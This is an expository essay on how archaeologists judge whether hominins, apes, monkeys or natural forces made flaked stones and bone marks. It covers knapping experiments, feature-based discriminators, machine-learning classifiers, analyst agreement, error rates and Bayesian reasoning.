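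The second study used flint and basalt. The target was a smooth, almond-shaped model with the average dimensions of 2,925 real handaxes. Two novices made five attempts between them. Three archaeologists who didn't know the purpose of the study then judged these pieces, along with practice pieces and handaxes made by expert knappers. They first classified each piece in their own words. The experimenter then asked whether they would be surprised to see it described as a handaxe, cleaver or pick in the scientific literature. (A cleaver is a large cutting tool with a broad, straight edge.)

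| Attempt | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novice, flint, first try | Core, close to Levallois | Levallois core | Discoid core |
| First novice, flint, second try | Large cutting tool; could pass as a cleaver | Bifacial tool; could pass as a handaxe | Core or biface |
| First novice, basalt | Core | Levallois-like core | Levallois core |
| Second novice, flint | Handaxe, or an unfinished one | Bifacial tool, or an unfinished one; could pass as a handaxe | Handaxe or core |
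| Second novice, basalt | Biface, large cutting tool or core; could pass as a cleaver | Core | Core |

All three judges accepted one piece as a handaxe, and one judge accepted a second piece. None of them mistook a practice piece for a handaxe. When a judge called something a handaxe, the experimenter also asked how well it matched the target on a scale from 1 to 9. The piece that all three accepted averaged 2.7, compared with 7.5 for the experts' handaxes.

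Ferar and colleagues conclude that a handaxe's shape is no longer secure evidence that its maker had copied the method from someone else. One handaxe is enough as a counterexample, but the conclusion then depends heavily on a single piece of flint, which one judge called a handaxe only when prompted and scored 1 out of 9. An archaeologist with a slightly stricter definition of a handaxe could reasonably say that both novices failed.

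The first novice was trying to make a handaxe but twice produced a piece that at least one judge called a Levallois core, the product of a technique that archaeologists usually consider more demanding. Such labels are evidently a poor guide to what a maker intended.

Another difficulty is that Moos, the expert, may have nudged the flakes in the right direction without noticing, since she knew that the second study was about handaxes and had made many herself. Ferar and colleagues think that any such help was small, because the results should have been far better if she had steered much, and she could not have steered at all in the glass study. Both points seem fair. But Moos also helped whenever she refused a flake as impossible, because the novice then learned something about how stone breaks. Better blinding would not remove this kind of help.

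The study therefore tested only whether someone could plan a handaxe without having seen one made. The novices had looked at a model, so they didn't have to invent the shape, and they didn't have to strike the stone. A beginner working alone with a hammerstone might never produce a handaxe.

Even for planning, the result applies only to crude handaxes. Later Acheulean handaxes are often more symmetrical, and their makers used more steps and tools. Modern knappers find them hard to make even with a teacher. Ferar and colleagues did not expect or obtain handaxes like these, which they consider a more promising sign of copying. The fact that someone can make a crude handaxe without an example to copy is therefore no reason to lower the estimate of ability for the maker of a refined one.

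### What apes do with the same materials

Apes are a better test of what a less able maker can do. In *Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours* (2022), Motes-Rodrigo, McPherron and colleagues gave five untrained zoo orangutans a block of chert, a concrete hammer, and boxes of food that they could open with a sharp edge.

Two of the orangutans, at a zoo in Norway, made no flakes at first. But one of them, a seven-year-old named Loui, picked up a flake the experimenter had made, held it in his mouth and pierced the cover of a box with it. The researchers then taught both animals to trade flakes for grapes, to make flakes seem valuable. They had fixed the chert to a metal platform for safety, but in two of these later trials Loui worked it loose and bashed it against the floor and walls. On one occasion three sharp pieces came off, the largest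 weighing 1.9 grams. He neither traded nor used them.

Loui thus did both parts of a toolmaker's work but never combined them. The other three orangutans, at a zoo in England, each watched at least 27 demonstrations of how to make a flake and cut with it. None detached a flake from the chert. One broke some pieces off a concrete hammer, and at least two were sharp enough to cut the rope on a box, but she didn't try to cut it.

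Chimpanzees did no better when Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues tested 11 of them at a sanctuary in Zambia and the Norwegian zoo for *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021). None made or used a flake. In older experiments, an orangutan and several bonobos had learned to do both, but those apes had grown up in close contact with people, and the orangutan and the first bonobos had watched humans do it. Bandini and colleagues also mention an earlier report of untrained captive capuchins that made and used flakes. If that report is right, some monkeys can make and use simple flakes, even though the chimpanzees, our much closer relatives, failed.

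### How much a failure counts

In Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues' experiment, an orangutan detached a flake only because the fitting that held the chert came loose. So apes' failures in such experiments may be partly due to chained hammers, fixed cores and short sessions.

Even with a perfect set-up, a run of failures leaves room for a fair amount of ability. Let *p* be the share of makers who would succeed. The chance that *n* independent makers all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

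*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 28 people in the German experiment had failed, the upper limit on the success rate would have been 10.1%. That result would have been compatible with one adult in ten being able to work out knapping alone, which is plenty for a technique to get started in a population. For the 11 chimpanzees, the limit is about 24%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

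Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples above 30: divide three by the number of patients. It also advises reviewers to ask how hard and for how long the researchers looked for the side effect, because the formula is useless if they would have missed it.

The formula also assumes that the makers are independent and a fair sample of their class. A thousand attempts by one orangutan therefore reveal rather little about orangutans in general, though they reveal a lot about that individual.

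### Sharp stones that nobody made

The simplest maker of a sharp stone may be a rockfall. In *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'?*, Eren, Lycett and colleagues (2025) argue that natural processes produce large numbers of usable sharp stones, which they call "naturaliths". Archaeologists have long known that natural forces can flake stone, but many have assumed that this is rare.

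Some of their examples come from Antarctica, where no ancient primate ever lived. Rocks collected there include flakes and cores that an archaeologist would probably attribute to hominins if they came from anywhere else. In the desert of Oman, members of the team saw thousands of sharp flakes that had split from rounded flint cobbles, apparently after floods cracked the cobbles and changes in temperature widened the cracks. In Serra da Capivara, the Brazilian park where the capuchins break stones, cobbles fall from a cliff and knock flakes off the ones below.

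Animals can make stone flakes just by walking. In an experiment that Eren and colleagues recount, two elephants walked 50 times over a bed of 4,300 pebbles and cobbles. Most of the resulting flakes were tiny, but 94 were longer than a centimetre.

Eren and colleagues base a hypothesis about the origin of knapping on this. Hominins who smashed bones for marrow may first have cut meat with the bone splinters, then used sharp stones they found, perhaps for a very long time, and only later learned to make them when they could not find enough.

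There is good evidence that natural flakes exist, but less evidence that they are abundant. A few stones from Antarctica that look worked show that such stones can form naturally, but not how common they are among ordinary broken rock. Eren and colleagues say that research is still needed on how often natural flakes occur in different settings and whether anyone can reliably tell them from hominin work. The story about knapping is more speculative still, because it requires evidence that hominins used these stones.

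### Should the simplest sufficient maker be the default?

If several kinds of maker could have produced a stone tool, an archaeologist has to choose which to assume at first. In *Resetting the null hypothesis*, Tennie, Premo and colleagues (2017) think that many archaeologists have chosen wrongly by assuming that early toolmakers learned by imitation or teaching, as people do now. They argue that anyone who begins with that assumption will never discover that it is false.

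They propose the opposite default, that archaeologists should treat an early stone tool as a "latent solution", something each individual could work out mostly alone, until the evidence rules that out. In their thought experiment, the island test, a hominin grows up alone on an island with good stone and a tough hide to cut, and has never seen a tool. If it makes an ordinary Oldowan flake, such flakes are no evidence of copying. Nobody can run this test on an extinct species, and the German experiment is the nearest available substitute.

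A complicated product doesn't by itself rule out a simpler maker. Tennie and colleagues point to beehives, which are regular and intricate even though bees don't teach one another to build them.

The rule protects against crediting makers with too much ability, but it can lead to more mistakes overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that toolmakers learned from one another at 70 of 100 sites, but only ten of those sites contain stones that nobody could have made without such learning. An archaeologist who follows the rule will never overrate the toolmakers, but will miss the learning at 60 sites. One who assumes learning everywhere will be wrong at only 30.

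It is a mistake to treat the default assumption of a simpler maker as a finding. Flakes that don't show copying don't rule it out, and archaeologists who forget this will systematically underrate makers who did ordinary work with plain tools.

It isn't always clear which maker is simpler, either. A hominin who works out knapping alone doesn't need the ability to copy, but probably needs to be better at solving problems than one who can watch a neighbour. Snyder and colleagues accept that if early hominins did not copy the technique, working memory, causal reasoning and motor control must have played a proportionally larger part. So the "simpler" maker has less of one ability and more of another, and the rule gives no way to weigh one against the other.

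### Luck, and the best of many attempts

A maker can also succeed by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. Suppose that a careless maker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a convincing tool each time it breaks a stone, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one such tool in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ.

| Attempts | Convincing tools expected | Chance of at least one |
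|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A hundred thousand attempts is not many, because a hundred monkeys that each knocked off one flake a day would reach that number in less than three years.

Suppose someone picks the best of those 100,000 stones and sends it to an archaeologist, who correctly notes that a careless maker would produce one that good only once in 10,000 tries. The stone by itself is hardly any evidence of skill, because a careless maker would almost certainly produce at least one like it in 100,000 tries. The archaeologist needs to know how many stones the collector passed over.

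The random knapping experiment shows how quickly selection can mislead. Only 1.6% of the blows removed a flake that looked planned, but those blows came from 11 of the 59 stones. At that rate, someone who worked through ten stones in the same way would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one such flake, and could then display that flake alone.

An archaeologist who knows the number of attempts can allow for it. If the piece is the best of 100,000, they should require features that a careless maker would produce less than about once in two million attempts, which keeps the risk of being fooled by luck below 5%. It is better still to look at everything the maker left, because ten good tools among 12 pieces are much stronger evidence of skill than ten among 100,000.

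Luck can't explain every artifact, but a calculation of the odds can easily be badly wrong if it treats each blow as independent. If a refined handaxe took 50 well-placed blows, and a careless maker had an even chance of placing each one well, such a calculation would put the chance of getting all 50 right at about one in a thousand trillion, and 100,000 attempts would make no practical difference. But when Moore used a random number generator to choose his blows, the way stone breaks kept pushing the cores towards similar proportions, and 26 of 59 stones passed through a handaxe-like stage, where multiplying the odds for each blow would have predicted none.

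## Choose features that separate the makers

A disputed flake may share features with hominin flakes, such as a sharp edge, a bulb of percussion and a few scars on the outer face. These similarities are little evidence of a hominin maker until someone has looked for the same features on flakes that hominins did not make. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of both hominin and monkey flakes have a sharp edge. A sharp edge is then consistent with a hominin maker but is no evidence for a hominin over a monkey. If 30% of hominin flakes have a faceted platform, but only 3% of monkey flakes do, then a faceted platform is good evidence of a hominin maker, even though most hominin flakes lack one.

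### How a feature earns its place

Relying mostly on their own expertise, some archaeologists had taken cobbles with simple flaking from Ice Age deposits in Alberta, Canada, as proof that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, long thought to be the earliest there. In *Distinguishing between naturally and culturally flaked cobbles*, Gillespie, Tupakka and Cluney (2004) replaced that expert judgment with a procedure.

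1. They took one collection of cobbles known to be natural and two known to be human work.
2. They recorded the same attributes on all of them.
3. They kept only the attributes that differed between the natural and the human collections by more than chance would explain, according to a chi-square test.
4. They gave every cobble, including the disputed ones, a point for each remaining attribute of human work that it had.
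5. They checked which of the known collections the disputed cobbles resembled in their scores.

The disputed cobbles from both sites scored more like the natural ones, and Gillespie and colleagues concluded that the sites provided no evidence of people before Clovis.

The main strength of the procedure is that the disputed cobbles had no influence on which attributes were kept. The known collections were bound to score differently from each other, because the attributes were picked to separate them. Testing how well such a score works therefore requires more cobbles of known origin that weren't used to pick the attributes, preferably from other places.

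### Barnes and the angle of the break

In the early twentieth century archaeologists argued over *eoliths*, crudely chipped stones from very old deposits that some took for the first human tools. Alfred Barnes, a professor of electrical engineering and amateur archaeologist, believed they were tools. In 1926 he and the collector James Reid Moir criticised a sceptic, Samuel Hazzledine Warren, who had exhibited models to support his case. Petch's *Alfred Schwartz Barnes and Technology* quotes their argument that nobody could yet tell certain disputed flakes from those of well-known Palaeolithic sites.

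But the resemblance would have been evidence of human work only if natural flakes didn't share it. Warren had reported in 1923 that flints cracked as the limestone around them weathered, and that pebbles in the same deposit then chipped them into tool-like shapes.

By 1939 Barnes was comparing genuine stone tools with natural look-alikes by measuring the angle between the surface that took the blow and the scar left by the flake. *Some criteria for recognizing stone artifacts* (Holstrom-Loving, 1994) reports his finding that angles above 90 degrees never made up more than 25% of the total in genuine collections from four Stone Age industries, but made up at least 40 to 50% in every collection of natural look-alikes. This is probably because a knapper looks for an acute edge, where a blow will free a flake, whereas shifting ground presses on whatever edge is in the way.

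The test is easy to apply backwards, because the angle between a detached flake's platform and its inner face lies on the other side of the break from the core's angle. An acute angle on the core therefore corresponds to an obtuse one on the flake, so Holstrom-Loving expects most angles measured on flakes to exceed 90 degrees. At four excavated sites in central Italy, over 90% of them did.

Barnes's test also needs a whole collection. Suppose that 25% of the angles are obtuse in a genuine collection and 45% in a natural one. Someone who measures only ten angles, and calls a collection natural if four or more are obtuse, will misjudge the genuine collection 22% of the time and the natural one 27% of the time. With 100 angles and a cutoff of 35, each error happens about 2% of the time. Calico Hills in California, which Louis Leakey had promoted as a very early human site, had enough stones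 for the test and failed it.

### Fifty artifacts against fifty geofacts

Peacock (1991), in *Distinguishing between artifacts and geofacts*, tested eleven features in a study of disputed flakes from Kirmington in eastern England. Peacock drew a random sample of 50 artifacts from two accepted archaeological sites and 50 geofacts from another site, and compared how often each feature occurred in the two samples. The features that distinguished artifacts from geofacts included a prominent bulb, small scars on the bulb, fine lines radiating from the point of impact, and two or more earlier scars on the outer face. Ripple lines and the presence of facets or cortex on the platform did not separate the groups.

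Peacock also scored features that depend on local conditions, such as stone brought from elsewhere and edges battered by rolling in water. The combined score classed most of the Kirmington flakes as artifacts. The same general method had counted against the Alberta cobbles, so the Kirmington result is some reassurance that the method doesn't just confirm its users' doubts.

However, a feature can pass a significance test and still separate the makers poorly. With 50 pieces on each side, a feature found on 25 artifacts and 15 geofacts would pass, with a *P* value of about 0.04. But half the artifacts would lack that feature and nearly a third of the geofacts would have it, so it would be weak evidence about any one flake. When many features are tested, some may also pass by luck. If eleven independent features had nothing to do with the maker, there would be a 43% chance that at least one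 passed at the 5% level. Luck can't explain all of Peacock's result, since more than half of the features passed, but it could explain one or two of them.

A more serious worry is that the artifacts and the geofacts came from different places, so any difference in the local flint, or in what had happened to it in the ground, would look like a difference between human and natural flaking.

### Two flakes from a mammoth dig

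In 2006 a student on a dig at Wenas Creek in Washington State found what looked like a stone flake 15 centimetres above a mammoth bone about 17,000 years old. Another turned up in 2007. If people had made the two pieces, and if the pieces were as old as the bones, they were evidence of people well before Clovis. Lubinski, Terry and McCutcheon (2014), in *Comparative methods for distinguishing flakes from geofacts*, tested the pieces in three ways. They checked them for features that earlier experiments had linked to knapped or natural stone, then compared them with natural stone from the same gravel, and finally scored the pieces, that natural stone and two sets of freshly knapped flakes on nine features.

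The earlier experiments disagreed more than one might expect. Mammoth Trumpet (2017), an archaeology news magazine, prints the team's list of features with the studies for and against each. Some of the features are listed below.

| Feature expected on knapped flakes | Studies for | Studies against |
|---|---|---|
| Scars on the outer face run along the flake | 5 | 0 |
| Several scars on the outer face | 4 | 0 |
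| A bulb of percussion | 2 | 2 |
| No cortex on the platform | 1 | 1 |
| Platform angle under 90 degrees | 1 | 3 |
| Ripple lines | 0 | 3 |

Only Barnes's study supports the platform angle. The list uses the angle on the outer side of the flake, which is related to the one Barnes measured but not the same, so the three later studies don't quite refute him. But they suggest that the angle is less dependable than his figures imply.

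The first piece had four features typical of artifacts, and the second had six. Each also had three features typical of geofacts. Both pieces fell well within the range of the knapped flakes and apart from the natural stone. Lubinski and colleagues say the pieces "cannot be easily dismissed" as the geofacts one would expect in that gravel, but that this does not prove they are artifacts.

That conclusion is fair. One reason not to go further is that the score gives every feature one point, as though each were separate evidence. But a pronounced bulb, a small scar on the bulb and fine cracks around it can all come from one hard blow, so a falling rock that happens to strike hard could add several points to the score.

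The other difficulty is that the diggers noticed the two pieces because they looked like flakes. According to Mammoth Trumpet, a single level five centimetres thick, in one pit 1.5 metres square, held 57 pieces of stone that someone could conceivably have made into tools. The layer was 20 to 50 centimetres thick and the dig ran for six summers, so the diggers probably passed over thousands of such pieces. Suppose one natural piece in 1,000 would score as high as the two candidates. The team's sample of 85 natural pieces would then include none 92% of the time, while 5,000 excavated pieces would include about five. The team used very angular pieces for its sample, which helps because those are the most likely to pass for flakes, but a sample of 85 is still too small to reveal a rare accident.

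### Capuchin flakes beside knapped ones

Peacock and Lubinski both compared human work with natural breakage, but testing flakes that a monkey might have made requires a comparison with monkey flakes. *Identifying intentional flake production at the dawn of technology* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) compared four groups of flakes. Capuchins made the first group by accident while striking stone on stone. Modern knappers made the next two on purpose, using two early techniques. For *freehand* knapping, they held the core in one hand and the hammer in the other. For *passive hammer* knapping, they swung the core against a stationary stone. The fourth group was a sample of Oldowan flakes from Olduvai Gorge.

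Besides the usual measurements and technological attributes, the team compared the flakes' three-dimensional shapes using geometric morphometrics. This method describes each object by the positions of matching points on its surface, so it can detect differences in form that length, width and thickness miss.

The capuchin flakes overlapped with the knapped ones in shape, size and technological attributes. But Proffitt and colleagues identified attributes that "may be critical" for telling accidental flakes from deliberate ones. They also found that the Oldowan flakes were more like the freehand flakes.

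The study's main strength is that the makers of the capuchin and experimental flakes were known. The result for the Oldowan flakes supports the view that their makers were knapping, though the overlap means that a single flake may be impossible to classify. The attributes need testing on monkey flakes from other places and other kinds of rock before anyone relies on them at a disputed site.

### A classifier that agreed with its labels

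A computer can also find the features itself. Emmitt, Masoud-Ansari and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for stone artifact identification*, trained a neural network on photographs of 3,868 flaked artifacts and 2,901 unworked rocks from Egypt, Australia and New Zealand. This kind of network slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge. Later filters combine these responses and can respond to whole shapes. Training adjusts the filters until the network's answers match the labels. It can be hard to find out afterwards which features the network uses.

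The team set aside 965 of the images for testing. The network's classifications matched the original labels on all of them. Two archaeologists who saw only the photographs agreed with the labels 99.4% and 94.8% of the time.

A summary of the project, *Automated stone artefacts classification using machine learning*, calls this "100% accuracy". But the labels were earlier judgments by archaeologists, so the test measured agreement with them. If they had mislabelled 50 of 1,000 stones, a program that reproduced every label would score 100%, while a better archaeologist who classified every stone correctly would score 95%.

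More generally, let *q* be the share of labels that are correct and *a* the share on which a program agrees with the labels. With two classes, and *a* and *q* both above one half, the program's true accuracy lies between

*a* + *q* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *q*|.

When *a* is 1, both limits equal *q*. A program that agrees perfectly with its labels is therefore exactly as accurate as they are, but the test does not measure the labels' accuracy.

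The labels here were probably nearly all correct, because the original analysts had held the stones and knew where they came from, and telling a flaked tool from an unworked rock is usually not hard. Emmitt and colleagues wanted to help sort very large numbers of stones where experts are scarce, and the result is encouraging for that purpose. They also acknowledge that the network alone cannot establish that an object is an artifact, because it detects conchoidal fracture, which can also occur naturally.

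At a disputed site, archaeologists disagree about whether the stones should be labelled as tools or as broken rock. A network trained on the opinions of either believers or sceptics will classify the stones as that group does, so it can't settle the dispute. The labels have to come from evidence other than the stones' appearance, such as watching a knapper or a monkey at work.

### Features that track the rock

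A feature may separate two collections only because they are made of different stone. Emmitt and colleagues saw a similar problem in their photographs. Most of the rocks were on a white background and many of the artifacts were on natural ground, so the network might have learned to tell them apart by background. The team therefore photographed 1,442 of the rocks on a tray of sand.

The type of rock is harder to deal with. Of the 2,901 unworked rocks, 2,342 were basalt, and none of the artifacts were. A rule that ignored all signs of flaking and called every piece of chert, flint, quartz, quartzite, silcrete or glass an artifact, and everything else an unworked rock, would match 6,670 of the 6,769 labels by the team's counts, or about 98.5%. The lower-scoring archaeologist might have scored higher by using this rule.

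The network may not have relied on rock type. If the 965 test images had the same mix of stone within each class as the whole collection, the rule would misclassify about ten of them. The network misclassified none, so it probably used something besides rock type, though perhaps only for a few images. Emmitt and colleagues note that nearly 800 of the artifacts were of coarser stone, which they expected to reduce the influence of the material. But almost all of those were quartzite or silcrete, and none of the unworked rocks were, so rock type was still enough to identify them as artifacts. Testing the network on a few hundred photographs of flaked basalt and unworked silcrete would show how much it depends on rock type.

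An apparent difference between makers can also disappear when the stone is the same. Proffitt and colleagues (2025) found relatively more flakes and fewer angular fragments at capuchins' nut-cracking sites than at macaques', but little sign of this difference when they counted only fine-grained stone, so the angular fragments indicated weathered limestone rather than macaques.

Poor stone can also make human knapping look natural. About 20% of the flakes that Karisa Terry knapped for the Wenas Creek study scored as low as natural stone. Terry attributed this largely to the local Ellensburg chert, which shattered as she worked it. A low score from a site with bad chert is therefore weak evidence against a human maker.

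### Features chosen after seeing the piece

Someone who studies a disputed stone closely will almost always find something unusual about it. Suppose there are 40 independent features an archaeologist might mention, and each occurs on 10% of geofacts. An ordinary geofact will have about four of them, and 98.5% of geofacts will have at least one. If an archaeologist examines a geofact with four and only then chooses those four as signs of human work, they can truthfully say that each is rare on geofacts and that only one geofact in 10,000 has all four. That figure isn't evidence that someone made the stone, because most other geofacts would have yielded a similar list.

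This mistake shows when someone applies the same list to new stones of known origin and finds the features no more common on human work than on natural stone. It can also show in the write-up, if the features that count change between sites without a reason, or if the write-up leaves out the features that the disputed piece lacks. Lubinski and colleagues avoided the mistake by taking their features from published experiments and by counting the geofact features on their two pieces as well as the artifact ones.

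Fixing the list of features in advance doesn't help if the stones were chosen for having those features, as the Wenas Creek pieces partly were. Scoring everything from the layer, or a random sample large enough to contain rare accidents, avoids this problem.

### A maker missing from the collections

A discriminator can assign an artifact only to the makers represented in its reference collections. If those collections contain hominin flakes and river-broken pebbles, a monkey's flake has to be assigned to one of those two groups, and it shares many features with the hominin flakes. Before 2016, no reference collection contained accidental monkey flakes of this kind. Proffitt told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Monkeys are making stone tools thought to be unique to humans*, that archaeologists had "only ever thought" such flakes were unique to hominins.

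This kind of failure is the hardest to notice because it doesn't show up in the test results. In 2015, an archaeologist could have built a score from hominin flakes and river pebbles, tested it on thousands more of each, and found it nearly perfect. More tests of the same kind would only have made the archaeologist more confident. Researchers exposed the fault by watching capuchins break stones and examining the pieces that fell off.

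Adding the missing maker can change which features are useful. Peacock found that platform facets did not help to tell artifacts from geofacts, but facets were among the features that differed between monkey and Oldowan flakes in the 2025 comparison. Scars on the outer face became less useful. They are among the best-supported signs of knapping rather than natural breakage, but most macaque flakes have them too, so one or two scars on a lone flake no longer rule out a monkey as its maker.

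Archaeologists who trace flint to its source face the same problem. Harding, Trippier and Steele (2004) point out that chemical analysis can easily rule out some sources of a flint tool, but that identifying the source requires knowledge of every possible source, which archaeologists rarely have. Likewise, showing that a flake is unlike anything the local river produces rules out the river, but it establishes that a hominin made the flake only if there were no other candidates.

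The possible makers depend on the place. In a New York farming district where natural chert is scattered over the land, they include the plough. *Shadow of Doubt or Doubtful Shadows*, a study of chert fragments from such land, found that no single attribute except stone foreign to the area could establish human work with certainty, but that a score combining attributes gave more confidence.

Some candidate makers can never be properly sampled. An article from the Essex Field Club warned that flint experiments cannot reproduce everything nature does, because "natural agencies are too big to be imitated" and have had far more time and stone to work with. Scientific American's *Monkeys Make Stone “Tools” That Bear a Striking Resemblance to Early Human Artifacts* raises the possibility that extinct monkeys and apes also left flakes. Nobody can watch an extinct ape make flakes, so any sample of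 its flakes would have been selected using the same features being tested.

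## Measure the errors and turn a match into a probability

After choosing a set of features, an archaeologist still has to find out how often they lead to the wrong maker. This requires objects whose origin the testers know for certain and the judges don't. Many tests of archaeologists don't use such objects. Instead, several analysts examine the same stones, and the researchers count how often their answers match. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since analysts who had all learned the same mistake would give the same wrong answer.

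Disagreement is more informative, because when two analysts give different answers to a yes-or-no question about a flake, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they differ on 30% of the flakes, their error rates must average at least 15%, even if nobody knows which answers were right.

### How well analysts agree

In *Replicability in Lithic Analysis*, Pargeter, Brooks and colleagues (2023) sent the same 100 flakes to 11 analysts, who averaged 18.5 years of experience. Each analyst recorded 38 attributes, mostly using definitions that the group had settled beforehand. The team scored agreement from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.6 as substantial agreement.

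All 17 attributes that the analysts measured, such as length and weight, passed. Seven of the 16 for which they chose a category failed, including platform shape. The total scar count for the outer face passed, but three of the four counts for parts of that face failed. The team recommended 17 of the 38 attributes for combining data from different analysts.

Conditions favored agreement because one skilled knapper had struck all the flakes from fine-grained chert. Worn flakes from a riverbed would probably produce more disagreement. Scores like Peacock's add up such attributes, so two careful archaeologists can give the same flake different totals.

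A test of cut marks on bone found worse agreement. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues had 11 analysts from one research tradition record 14 features on 30 experimental marks, and compared the varied answers to people's responses to Rorschach ink blots. Merritt, Pante and colleagues object in *Don't cry over spilled ink* (2019) that the published results don't include the correct answer for any mark. The sample also contained no trampling marks or other look-alikes, so it can't show how often an analyst would mistake one for a cut mark. Merritt and colleagues are right, but the disagreement still means that some answers were wrong.

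In another test, the researchers knew whether each knapper was right-handed or left-handed. Archaeologists had published several features of a flake that supposedly show which hand the knapper favored. Five experienced analysts used them on 344 flakes from 18 knappers, nine of them left-handed, and did no better than chance. They agreed significantly on only one feature, and individual analysts often contradicted their own earlier answers. An archaeologist who had used the same features on an ancient site would have had no way to notice the problem.

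### Marks and breaks of known origin

The most detailed error rates come from studies of marks on bones. Keevil and colleagues (2026) assembled 946 marks with known causes in *A comparative bone surface modification database for revealing the origins and evolution*. The marks came from cutting with stone tools, smashing with hammerstones to reach the marrow, chewing by carnivores and crocodiles, and trampling by cows. The team scanned each mark in three dimensions and took 12 measurements, such as its depth, width and opening angle.

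A statistical program then sorted the marks into the four kinds and got 76% right, where guessing would have got 25%. A second method got 74% right on all four kinds, 79% when separating only cut marks from trampling marks, and 83% when separating only tooth marks from hammerstone marks. The table shows the first program's results.

| True cause | Marks | Classified correctly | Most common error |
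|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 411 | 322 (78%) | Trampling (64) |
| Hammerstone | 90 | 69 (77%) | Tooth (17) |
| Tooth | 313 | 253 (81%) | Hammerstone (27) |
| Trampling | 132 | 74 (56%) | Cutting (40) |

The overall accuracy averages over large differences between types of mark. The program mistook 30% of the trampling marks for cut marks, but only 4% of the tooth marks. When it classifies a mark as a cut mark, that is good evidence that a tooth didn't make it, but rather weak evidence that trampling didn't. An archaeologist therefore needs the error rate for whichever alternative is plausible at the site.

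Error rates can also vary within one kind of mark. Only 22 of the 411 cut marks came from unmodified stones, which hominins might have used before anyone made tools. The program misclassified 16 of these 22 as tooth marks (73%), compared with eight of the other 389 cut marks (2%). One butcher made all 22, so the 73% is rough, but it suggests that the program is least reliable for the simplest technology. That technology is at issue at Dikika in Ethiopia, where 3.4-million-year-old bones bear marks that researchers have argued over for more than a decade, attributing them to hominins with unmodified stones, to crocodiles or to trampling.

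In *Using machine learning on new feature sets extracted from 3D models*, Yezzi-Woodley, Terwilliger and colleagues (2022) tried to tell whether people or spotted hyenas had broken a bone. People had broken 275 of the 463 fragments with a hammerstone and anvil, and hyenas at two zoos had broken the other 188. Seven kinds of program averaged 77% accuracy.

Always answering "people" would have been right for 59% of the fragments, so the gain over a constant guess is smaller than it looks. The uneven mix of species is a bigger problem. Hyenas produced all 64 white-tailed deer fragments, while both hyenas and people produced elk fragments. A rule that assigned every deer fragment to hyenas and every elk fragment to people would have been right 73% of the time. The programs weren't given the species, but their measurements included each fragment's volume and length, and elk are much larger than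 white-tailed deer. Some of the 77% may therefore reflect the size of the animal rather than who broke the bone. Yezzi-Woodley and colleagues acknowledge that the species are unbalanced.

Other researchers have reported 100% accuracy on similar problems. Keevil and colleagues are sceptical because marks from different causes overlap in shape. They checked the published code for one analysis that had reported perfect results in 1,000 runs, and found that the features inadvertently included the correct answer. When they removed the answer, accuracy fell to about 85%.

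### Two directions of error

A blind test of stone tools shows why a discriminator needs a separate rate for each direction of error. In *Making Sense of Residues on Flaked Stone Artefacts*, Rots and colleagues (2016) gave three analysts 30 flakes, 14 used and 16 unused, and asked which ones had been used. The analysts used microscopes to look for traces of wood, meat and other materials.

Each analyst recognised between 11 and 14 of the used flakes but only three or four of the unused ones. On first inspection, one analyst judged 12 of the 14 used flakes (86%) and 11 of the 16 unused flakes (69%) to be used. That analyst was therefore only about 1.25 times as likely to answer "used" for a used flake as for an unused one, so the answer is almost worthless as evidence.

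The unused flakes had picked up residues from their manufacture, from the soil or from handling. Rots and colleagues designed the test to see whether such residues cause confusion, so the error rate may be lower for an ordinary collection. The result is still a reason to be cautious about any study that reports only how many true cases the experts found.

### No general rate for worked and natural stone

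Archaeologists seem to have no field-wide figure for how often they mistake a geofact or a monkey's flake for hominin work, or the reverse. Pargeter and colleagues list 12 earlier studies of how consistently analysts record stone artifacts. Those studies cover attributes such as length, rock type and whether a piece is a blade, but not whether anyone had worked the stone.

The closest tests measured other things. Emmitt and colleagues scored their two archaeologists against earlier labels, not known origins. *Documenting Differences between Early Stone Age Flake Production Systems* uses flakes of known origin and reports that a statistical program assigned 87.4% of experimental flakes to the right production method. The figure was 82% when all the flakes were of one rock, silcrete, and the program judged each flake without having trained on it. But modern people made all the flakes, so the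 result doesn't show whether a less able maker could have produced such flakes.

At a disputed site, the best substitute is a local test. Someone knaps the local stone, mixes the flakes with natural pieces from the same gravel, and has archaeologists sort them without labels. This gives only approximate error rates. If the archaeologists misjudge 17 of 100 natural pieces, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 26%. It may also differ for ancient pieces, since wear and weathering remove some of the features visible on fresh ones.

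### From a match to a probability

Suppose that a discriminator with known error rates judges that an artifact exceeds the band. The probability that the artifact does exceed it depends on those error rates and on the *base rate* *π*, the share of above-band artifacts among those examined.

The other number we need is the *likelihood ratio*, *L*. This is how many times more probable the observed features are for an above-band artifact than for one within the band. Among all the artifacts examined, a share *π* · P(features | above) are above the band and have these features, and a share (1 − *π*) · P(features | within) are within the band and have them. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an artifact with these features is above the band:

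odds = *L* · *π* / (1 − *π*).

This is Bayes' rule. To turn the odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

In an example with invented rates, 5% of artifacts are above the band, and a discriminator detects 83% of those but also wrongly flags 17% of the artifacts within the band. Of 2,000 artifacts, 100 are above the band and 1,900 are within it. The discriminator flags 83 of the 100 and 323 of the 1,900, so only 83 of the 406 flagged artifacts, or about 20%, are above the band.

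Here *L* is 83/17, or about 4.9. With the same discriminator, other base rates give very different results.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged artifact exceeds the band |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

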